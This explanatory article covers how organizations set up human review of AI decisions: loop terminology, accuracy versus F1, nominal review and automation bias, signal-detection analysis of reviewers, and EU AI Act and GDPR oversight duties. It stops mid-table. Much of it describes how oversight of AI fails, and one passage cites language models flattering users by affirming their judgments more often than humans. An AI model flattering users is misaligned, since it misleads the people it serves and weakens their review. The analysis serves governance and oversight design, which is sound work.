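# Values-based frameworks for human review of AI systems in organizations

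## What human review of AI is, and what accuracy scores leave out

Human review of AI means having people check what an artificial intelligence system recommends or does, with the power to change it. Banks, hospitals, employers, social media companies and government departments use it in some form. A bank's software scores a loan application, and a credit officer looks at the score before the bank sends its decision. A hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency, and a nurse can move someone up the queue. The person who checks is called the reviewer, and rejecting or changing an output is called an override. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override, and the catch rate is the share of wrong or unfair outputs that they stop. A reviewer can have a high override rate and a low catch rate by overriding the wrong cases.

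Organizations have people review AI systems partly because software makes mistakes. But people affected by a decision expect not only a correct answer but also fair treatment, a chance to object, and somebody who answers for the outcome. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, includes a UK government survey in which 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. A values-based framework is an organization's written set of rules on which ethical values human review must protect, and how.

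### Where people enter

People take part in AI operations before the system runs, during individual decisions, and over the months it stays in use.

The work before release is mostly labelling and rating. *What is human-in-the-loop?*, Stryker's explainer for IBM, describes the main forms. People mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", and a model learns the difference from their labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and engineers use those judgments to train a second model that scores new answers the way people would. In active learning, the system sends a person only the cases where its confidence is low, which saves much expensive labour.

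Approving single outputs, as a credit officer does with a loan file, is closer to what most people imagine human review to be. Monitoring is slower. Reviewers read samples of past decisions, look for patterns in complaints, and check whether the system still behaves as it did at launch.

All of this is called "human in the loop", which causes confusion. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use the phrase both for a worker who labels training data and for a manager who can, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the firm Marsh McLennan make a similar complaint in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that has only paid for labelling could truthfully claim to have humans in the loop, even if nobody there ever looks at a decision about a customer. Labellers do shape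 a system's values by deciding what counts as abuse or as a good answer, but they cannot stop a particular refusal from reaching an applicant.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Terms such as "human in the loop" have a long history in the debate about autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". Civilian uses of the terms keep the same basic idea.

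*Human-in-the-loop* means that a person must act on an AI output before it takes effect. If software recommends refusing a loan, for example, no decision reaches the applicant until a credit officer confirms or reverses the recommendation. Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate, because the process cannot finish without that person. Without the officer, the refusal would be fully automatic, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making) gives such a refusal as an example of a significant decision.

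*Human-on-the-loop* means that the AI acts while a person watches and can step in. A content filter on a social network usually works this way. The filter removes thousands of posts an hour by itself, and a moderator can restore one or turn off a rule that misfires. Baum and Laux call this a switch and add that how useful it is depends on timing. A moderator at a live dashboard can save the post, whereas one who reviews the logs later can only improve future decisions. People can also set limits in advance on what the system may do, which is sometimes the only option when it acts too fast for anyone to follow.

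*Human-in-command* means that people decide whether and how to use the AI at all, and keep the final decision. This definition comes from *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body that the European Commission set up in 2018. In the everyday case, people decide not to deploy the system. For example, a city's managers might reject fraud-detection software after a trial because they conclude that it would accuse too many innocent residents. Either the provider, which develops the system, or the deployer, which uses it, may make the decision.

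Sources disagree about whether shaping a system in advance counts as human review. The High-Level Expert Group on AI counts intervention during a system's design as part of being on the loop. The ICO, the UK regulator, is stricter in *Meaningful human involvement*, its findings about recruitment software. It says that helping to design a scoring model does not count as human involvement in the model's decisions, because the design work happens long before anyone applies for the job. Baum and Laux take a middle position, counting limits set in advance only if they concern a specific deployed system and people later revise them in light of what happens. The ICO's view seems right for someone who wants to know whether anybody looked at their case.

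The expert group considered human-in-the-loop review, meaning human intervention in every decision cycle, neither possible nor desirable in many cases. It added that less oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance. Dinstein and Kim would have a person review a chatbot's decision to approve a reimbursement before it takes effect, but not its directions to the right form. The choice is harder for AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions instead of giving one answer, because requiring approval at every step removes most of the point of using an agent. In *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lawyers at Burges Salmon expect that reviewers will find it difficult to oversee an agent's whole process independently.

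### What the scores measure

Technical performance measures are numbers that describe how well a system does its task. The best known is accuracy, the fraction of predictions the model got right on examples it had not seen in training. Others include response time and error rate. The expert group warned that accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure and suggested also looking at false positives, false negatives and the F1 score.

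An invented lender shows why. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 would fail to repay. A model that approves everybody is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90%, and it has not identified one defaulter. A better model flags 100 people as likely defaulters and is right about 60 of them. The 40 flagged people who would have repaid are false positives, and the 40 defaulters whom the model missed are false negatives. Accuracy is now 92%. Precision (the share of flagged people who really would default) is 0.6, and recall (the share of real defaulters whom the model flags) is also 0.6. The F1 score combines them:

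F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6

This number makes the system look much worse than 92% does, and it is more useful. But it doesn't show who the 40 wrongly refused people are. Both scores would be the same whether those people lived all over the city or 35 of them lived in one poor district. Accuracy also counts a mistake that costs the bank some money the same as one that makes a family lose a house.

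An analyst can calculate error rates for each district, which is also a good technical measure. But somebody first has to choose to compare districts rather than ages or sexes, and then decide how large a gap is too large, and no calculation settles either question. Averages have another weakness. The ICO points out in *What is ADM?* (2026) that what is true of a large part of the population may not be true of an individual. It also notes that children, people in precarious finances and people with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision. An organization that counts complaints to find its errors will therefore probably undercount the ones that do the most harm.

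Test data doesn't cover contestability or accountability at all. Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered. Whether a loan applicant has it depends on the lender's procedures, and a lender could ignore every complaint even if its model scored 99%. Accountability, which in the expert group's glossary means being responsible for an action and able to explain the reasons for it, also depends on those procedures. The glossary's entry for "redress by design" includes ways to put right "the wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system".

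Australia's "robodebt" program is the standard example of efficiency crowding out everything else. *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how, from 2015, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records and treated every discrepancy as an overpayment. Because the method averaged income over the year, someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were out of work and properly claiming benefits. Officials had previously used averaging only to find discrepancies, and staff then investigated the 20,000 most extreme cases before asking anyone for money. The new system dropped the investigation and sent a demand in every case. Recipients had to disprove the debt, and those who did not reply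 were referred to a debt collector. In 2020 the government scrapped the program and announced refunds for 470,000 wrongly issued debts, worth A$721 million.

Part of this was ordinary inaccuracy that a comparison with real payslips would have exposed. But a better model would not have fixed the reversed burden of proof or the treatment of silence as guilt, because neither was a prediction error. According to the article, attention to several values, with human checks at key points, would very likely have prevented the scandal, though this is a judgment in hindsight. The government expanded the program and removed the investigators at the same time, so nobody can say how well the old checks would have worked at the new volume.

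### What makes a framework formal

A formal framework has named values, assigned roles, written procedures, records, and consequences for not meeting a requirement. Many documents have one or two of these. The table shows how a hypothetical lender might address fairness in three kinds of document.

| Document | What it contains | What follows if staff ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | "We treat every applicant fairly." | Nothing, or embarrassment |
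| Technical quality check | The model must reach 92% accuracy on test data | Engineers retrain the model; nobody looks at who bears the errors |
| Formal values-based framework | A named credit officer reads each refusal, can reverse it, and records a reason; a manager compares refusal rates between districts every month | The manager suspends the model when the gap passes a set limit |

Dinstein and Kim argue that an organization should name the value first and then choose the reviewer, because different values call for different people. If the aim is accuracy, the reviewer needs to know the subject. If the aim is transparency, they need to understand how the system works. If the aim is fairness, the organization has to define it and say how to measure it before anyone can review for it. Records allow an outsider to check any of this later, and Stryker points out that an audit trail can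 show why a reviewer overturned a decision. Before launch, many frameworks also require an impact assessment, which is a written account of whom the system may affect and how, and release criteria, which are the conditions the system must meet before anyone uses it.

*ALTAI* is a good source of material for a formal framework, though by this test it is not one itself. It has seven named requirements and dozens of pointed questions, such as whether reviewers have had specific training and whether there is a "stop button". But organizations may use this self-assessment as they see fit, and a bad answer has no consequence unless the organization imposes one.

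### From principles to rules

Company frameworks grew out of a wave of principles published between about 2016 and 2019. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a body for discussing good practice, and Google published its own AI principles in 2018. Governments published similar principles. The High-Level Expert Group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which drew more than 500 comments in draft. The guidelines list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements, and name the three loop arrangements as ways to achieve oversight.

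Employees could learn from principles of this kind what to care about, but not what to do in their daily work. The next step was to turn the principles into questions, then into duties. The expert group tested its assessment list with organizations in the second half of 2019, including through fifty in-depth interviews, and published the final version in July 2020. Some companies went further and wrote rules that bind their product teams. The best known is Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, public since 2022. Legislators followed with requirements for human oversight, above all in the EU AI Act.

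### Review on paper

Automation bias and nominal review can undermine even a well-written framework. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Nominal review* is review that exists on paper while the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. They often occur together, and Burges Salmon treat them almost as one, but they need different remedies. Automation bias affects a reviewer's judgment, even when the reviewer has full power to object. Nominal review is a fault in how the organization has set up the job, so a reviewer cannot fix it by being more sceptical.

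In government research on UK organizations that use AI, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and "checking" may cover anything from a careful reading to a glance. When the ICO looked at recruitment software, most employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the regulator saw indicated that employers were using them to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

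An ICO case study shows how human review can become nominal without any bad intent. A tool grades candidates red, amber or green, and gives the hiring manager each candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores but, with many applications to get through, concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The candidates who fail therefore get only nominal review under the same procedure that gives successful candidates real review, although they need it most.

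The regulator was already worried about this in 2019, when Binns and Gallo's *Automated Decision Making* discussed how organizations could make human reviews meaningful. According to Data Protection Report's summary, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers need the authority to override the system and the confidence that nobody will penalize them for it, and monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement is not enough to show carelessness, because if a system is right 97% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 97% of the time and look much like a careless one who agrees with everything. The override rate alone cannot separate them. An organization also needs the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch,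 and to measure it needs an independent way of knowing which outputs were wrong.

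## What theory says a reviewer needs in order to protect a value

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) consider a reviewer effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each condition guards against a different failure. A credit officer may let a wrong refusal through because she has no power to stop it, does not know it is wrong, is too tired to read the file, or does not care. The researchers draw on computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, and they see reducing risk as the main purpose of review.

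### Four conditions

*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power they need depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while a reviewer of software that ranks university applicants might only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that everyone ignores by default, don't count. If the lender's software emails the refusal before the officer opens the file, she may be unable to change the outcome even if she judges the case correctly.

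*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk exists and which action would reduce it. The reviewer may need to know something about the society the system operates in, but does not need perfect knowledge. An officer who can override the model but sees only a score and a recommendation cannot tell that it marked an applicant down for a year of maternity leave, so she has no way of choosing which cases to override. The order of information also matters, because people who see a score first tend to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues therefore mention the option of showing reviewers the AI's output only after they have formed their own view.

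*Self-control* means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. The examples are mostly about working conditions rather than character. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, review fails even if the reviewer has a working stop button and understands the vehicles well. Lack of sleep has the same effect.

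*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who reviews university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. A more ordinary problem is a conflict of roles. A manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the shortlist may find that the two duties require inviting different people. Record-keeping can also undermine good intentions. Having to explain decisions may make reviewers more careful, but if they have to file a report after every override, some will let doubtful outputs pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions and suggests that designers cannot stop a reviewer with bad intentions, but could make good intentions more likely by making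 the work motivating and satisfying.

The list is useful mainly because each failure needs a different remedy. Training helps an officer who does not understand the model, but it does little for one whose manager reverses all her overrides. The list is less useful for deciding whether a particular reviewer passes. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, since a factory and an admissions office need different things, and they do not say how much effectiveness is enough. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, instead defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An organization can check the four conditions before launch, but it has to wait for evidence of results. It probably needs both, because a reviewer might satisfy a checklist based on the conditions and still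 miss most of the unfair outputs.

### Blame without control

Sterz and colleagues also point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what makes a person morally responsible for something. An effective reviewer is then a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The equation has an uncomfortable consequence for employers. A reviewer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the harm that gets past them, whatever their job description says. (The authors warn against reading this as an account of legal liability, which varies between legal systems.)

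The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached responsibility through the debate about autonomous weapons. Their 2018 account of "meaningful human control" has two requirements. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. A lender's model fails tracking if it still penalizes certain postcodes after the lender has decided that postcodes should not count. The lender fails tracing if no one understands both the model and what a refusal does to a family, because that knowledge is split between its engineers and its credit officers.

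Sterz and colleagues describe what one reviewer needs, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the whole arrangement, including the designers. The difference matters in practice because giving a credit officer a working override button does not make the model respond to the right reasons, and a model could respond to them quite well without anyone reading individual files.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Suppose a lender gives one officer 400 refusals to confirm in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a newspaper later finds that the refusals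 were discriminatory, the lender can blame the officer because she signed every one.

*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, suggests that people in this position partly recognize it. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. But the study measured the overseers' own perceptions, whereas Elish is concerned with what other people conclude.

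*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for something very close to nominal review. Such oversight can go on for years without anyone taking the blame if nobody outside notices the errors. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organizations test reviewing power directly, set a minimum time for safety-critical reviews, give reviewers the original evidence, name one person responsible for the safety of the whole system, and decide in advance which failures would require stopping the system or rolling it back. The article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common fictional oversight is.

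### What a single case can show

Even a reviewer with time, authority and the full file cannot see everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that grew out of a research seminar, divides the work into two layers. The *task layer* contains the AI system, the job it does, any people who do the job with it, and the rules they work under. The *oversight layer* contains the people who monitor the task layer and intervene, and their own tools and procedures. In the paper's hospital example, the task layer includes software that flags possible bleeding on head scans and a radiologist who uses the flags to make a diagnosis. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the software's performance.

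The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. The radiologist is a user of the software when she makes a diagnosis and an overseer when she corrects a false flag or reports a series of them. This is convenient for a small hospital, but it creates the kind of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In *real-time oversight*, a person corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. In *systemic oversight*, people look at many outputs over days or weeks and retrain the model, redesign it, or change how staff work with it. In *compliance oversight*, people enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. An overseer who cannot fix a problem should be able to pass it on, as when a radiologist who keeps seeing the same false flag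 reports it to the developers.

Group fairness is their example of something that people monitor across many decisions. An officer at the invented lender reads a refusal from a poor district. It looks reasonable because the applicant has a low income and high debts, and the next forty refusals look reasonable too. A manager who compares applicants with similar finances may find that the lender refuses 30% of them in that district and 15% elsewhere. No single file contains this information, so reading more carefully would not have helped the officer. Under the four conditions, she has no epistemic access to group fairness. A manager who looks only at averages, however, would miss a single insulting letter. The table extends this reasoning to other values that a lender might want to protect.

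| Value | What the reviewer of one refusal can see | What requires a wider view |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Whether the letter is respectful | Whether the lender's standard letters cause complaints |
| Treating like cases alike | Nothing, without a similar file to compare | Whether officers decide similar files differently |
| Group fairness | Almost nothing | Whether refusal or error rates differ between groups |
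| Contestability | Whether the letter explains how to object | Whether anyone who objects ever succeeds |
| Accountability | Whether a named person signed | Whether that person had the time and authority to refuse |

A framework that assigns fairness only to the people who approve individual outputs will therefore miss an important part of it. But dividing the work also carries a risk. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that responsibility could become unclear between two designated overseers. They also applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises suggest that the template helps people plan oversight, but the researchers did not test whether it reduces harm.

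In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) proposes a relational theory in which the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. She objects to treating oversight as a relationship between one person and one machine. On this view, reviewers develop expertise by working with others rather than carrying it from job to job, and an AI system can interrupt that process. A professional who gets a confident-looking risk score may stop asking colleagues for advice, and they would then all miss conversations that would have taught them to judge difficult cases.

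Banks supports this with a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did. The support is indirect, since flattering a user is different from weakening a team of reviewers. Still, she identifies something an organization could easily remove without noticing. For example, two credit officers who compare files over lunch might discover the problem with the poor district long before anyone builds a dashboard for it.

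### Two kinds of error

Reviewers can fail by passing a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses both errors with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on imperfect evidence. Each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, but some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides an output when their suspicion passes a level called the criterion. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and *response bias* is how readily they report an error, given the same evidence.

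Let H be the catch rate, and let F be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas in this form:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first number, d', measures sensitivity. It is zero for a reviewer who overrides wrong and correct outputs equally often. The second, c, gives the position of the criterion. A high c means the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before overriding, and a negative c means they override readily.

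Suppose the lender employs two reviewers to check refusals. Reviewer A catches 40% of the wrong refusals and overturns 2% of the correct ones. Reviewer B catches 70% of the wrong refusals and overturns 10% of the correct ones.

A: d' = −0.25 − (−2.05) = 1.80 and c = −(−0.25 − 2.05) / 2 = 1.15

B: d' = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.80 and c = −(0.52 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.38

They are equally good at telling a wrong refusal from a correct one. B just needs less evidence to act. If 50 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, their work looks like this:

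| Per 1,000 refusals | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals caught | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong refusals missed | 30 | 15 |
| Correct refusals overridden | 19 | 95 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 13% |

Replacing A with B would correct 15 more wrong refusals but lead to 76 more loans to people who will not repay, or about five bad loans for each refusal corrected. B is the better choice if the lender thinks a wrong refusal is more than about five times as bad as a bad loan. Otherwise A is better. Measuring the reviewers cannot settle this, because it depends on how much the lender cares about each kind of harm. The ratio also depends on how many of the model's refusals are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, B would correct 60 more of them and lead to 64 more bad loans.

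The lender makes 50 wrong decisions without review, 49 with A and 110 with B, so judged by accuracy alone, A appears almost useless and B harmful. That conclusion follows only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, writes that there is no right answer to how strong the evidence must be, and that instructions and incentives can influence where people set this criterion. If the lender does not set it, each reviewer will, and two applicants with identical files may get different decisions.

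Automation bias should raise c, because the reviewer needs more evidence to go against the machine. It may also lower d' if the reviewer stops looking at the evidence. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, a preference for human predictions even when automated ones are more accurate. Algorithm aversion would lower c. According to the same article, there is no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are, so an organization cannot assume that its reviewers err in one direction.

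The design of the screen can also shift the criterion. Benk and Miller asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no AI help, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without getting a recommendation. People who received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than those without AI, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower. Overall accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, and c did not differ significantly between people without AI and those who explored the evidence. The participants were solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to people checking credit files for unfair decisions. But the result suggests that an organization could change its reviewers' standards by redesigning a page, and that accuracy figures would not reveal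 the change.

Langer and colleagues point out that when the errors are unfair outputs, the analysis also depends on the organization's chosen standard of fairness. Suppose the lender's model marks down part-time workers, most of whom are women, and an officer overrides its refusal of one of them. If the lender's standard is equal treatment of equal incomes, and a full-time worker with the same income would have been accepted, the officer has caught an unfair output. If the standard permits any factor that predicts repayment, and part-time work predicts it, she has overridden a correct refusal. Her d' differs between the two standards even though her decision is the same. A high d' for unfairness therefore means that a reviewer applies the chosen standard well, even if that standard is a bad one.

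The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs. If a reviewer never overrides anything, H and F are both zero and z has no finite value, so an analyst has to adjust the figures first. The organization also needs enough outputs that it knows are wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors and counting how many the reviewers detect. The lender would also have to count overrides of outputs it knows are correct, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

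### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of outputs is "conceptually incoherent" for many uses of general-purpose AI. They use the term to mean systems built on large language models that will attempt any task a person can describe. In their example of narrower software, a tool gives a suspect a risk score and the police know the tool's error rate. An officer can then add facts the tool lacks and decide whether the score makes sense, without repeating the calculation. But a language model that summarizes a case file, they argue, does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in the summary, she must either already know the correct analysis, in which case she didn't need the summary, or work it out herself,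 which is the job the tool was meant to save her.

The argument is strongest for omissions. If a summary leaves out an earlier report of violence, nothing in the text looks wrong, and the officer will find the gap only by reading the file. The argument is weaker for errors in what the summary includes, because an officer can check a date against the original in a few seconds, or notice that two paragraphs contradict each other, without doing a full analysis herself.

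Full checking can also save some time. Suppose that reading a file takes 40 minutes and writing the summary takes 20. An officer who reads everything and then corrects the machine's draft might save 15 of the 60 minutes, much less than a police force would hope for. Relins and Birks describe a trade-off when they write that these tools can deliver the promised automation only to the extent that oversight is relaxed. The word "incoherent" fits a plan that counts on both saving the whole hour and finding every error.

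One reply is to review selectively. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could identify job applicants whom the AI has obviously assessed fairly, so that the reviewer can concentrate on the rest. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that alerts people to outputs they should check. If a monitor flagged one case file in ten, and an officer spent 40 minutes on each flagged file, review would take an average of 4 minutes per file. But it would catch fewer bad summaries. If the monitor flags 60% of them and the officer catches 70% of those flagged, the combined catch rate is 42%. Checking a random sample of the unflagged files as well would at least show what the monitor misses.

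Free text makes the monitor's job harder. Relins and Birks give the example of a model that describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" where it would call another's "distressed". They also doubt that a police force can select outputs for review by how much is at stake. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The force could partly address this by requiring a check when someone uses a summary for a serious decision, rather than when the software writes it. That would not address the combined effect of thousands of small uses, which worries Relins and Birks at least as much.

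The other reply is to review the system instead of each output. Experienced officers could summarize 200 closed cases, compare their summaries with the machine's, and count what the machine left out, separately for different groups of victims and suspects. The police force would have to repeat this work for each version of the tool, but not for each case. Relins and Birks answer that experts have no agreed criteria, methods or body of evidence for evaluating general-purpose AI, and that findings from one use transfer poorly to another. This is a good objection to a general claim that a model is safe for police work, but a weaker objection to testing one defined task in one police force. They recommend pausing operational use until researchers have developed evaluation methods for specific policing tasks, which they consider feasible. They therefore accept that evaluating the system could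 work in principle, but disagree with police forces about whether anyone can do it well enough now.

Reviewing samples and testing the system can both reduce errors, but neither ensures that a person has looked at a particular case. A framework that promises a human check of every decision has to include the cost of reviewers' time, and an organization that uses samples or system tests instead should not promise this check to the people affected.

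## What laws and standards require of human review

Some organizations are legally required to have humans check their AI systems. The most detailed such law is the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems in the European Union according to the risk they pose. Its rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so most fall outside these rules.

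### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of credit software might build in a button that holds back a refusal letter and instruct the lender to have a second officer read every tenth file.

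The provider must also enable reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the credit officer from the earlier examples.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | What it could mean for a credit officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the model is weak on self-employed applicants, and she can see a sudden jump in refusals |
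| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to follow a score even against the evidence |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether 0.7 is a probability of default or a rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output | She can approve a loan that the model would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop the refusals from going out without losing anyone's application |

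These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective review. The abilities to understand and interpret give the officer epistemic access, and the abilities to override and stop give her causal power. The list does not cover her intentions, which a software provider could hardly control.

The list does not require a person to approve every output either. A lender could meet it with human-on-the-loop review, where the model sends refusals and an officer monitors it. Article 14 requires human-in-the-loop review only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent, trained and authorized people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate, although a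 false match in those fields can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

The duty on automation bias is the most unusual of the five. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias arises at the deployer and has organizational and motivational causes as well as technical ones. A provider can add an on-screen warning for the officer but cannot reduce her caseload. Enforcement is also difficult, because to prove that she relied too much on the model, an authority would need to know the correct decision, and in many cases nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research on the bias.

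### What the deployer owes the reviewer

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these terms. For the lender, competence would presumably include some knowledge of credit and discrimination, and training would cover this model. Authority would mean that an override stands without a manager's permission. Support would include the full file, a colleague to ask, and enough time.

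The Act's weak point is the time reviewers get. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, criticize it for not specifying how deployers should organize oversight or how long it should last. Article 26 sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. An authority could argue that 72 seconds per refusal is too little for an officer, but it would have to rely on the general phrase "necessary support".

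Deployers have other duties that make review easier to check. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

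Until the rules changed in 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they now only have to support its development, and need not guarantee any individual's level. The stricter duty to give reviewers of high-risk systems the necessary competence remains.

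### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, confirms both dates, states that they do not depend on the publication of technical standards, and advises companies not to plan for another extension.

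Many older systems may never have to meet these duties. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. One early sale also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, a former co-negotiator of the Act, who warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to sell the riskiest systems early. Because providers revise most software often, the number of systems that remain exempt will depend on what authorities count as a significant change. Data protection law already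 applies to these systems when they make decisions about people.

### When a person counts as involved

The AI Act requires human oversight. Data protection law instead usually exempts decisions from its special rules on automated decisions if an organization's staff really take part in them. This gives organizations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. The table compares the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK version as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology.

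| Text | Operative words | What the reviewer must be able to do | What follows without such a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Change the decision after considering all the relevant data, according to EU regulators' guidelines | A significant decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents |
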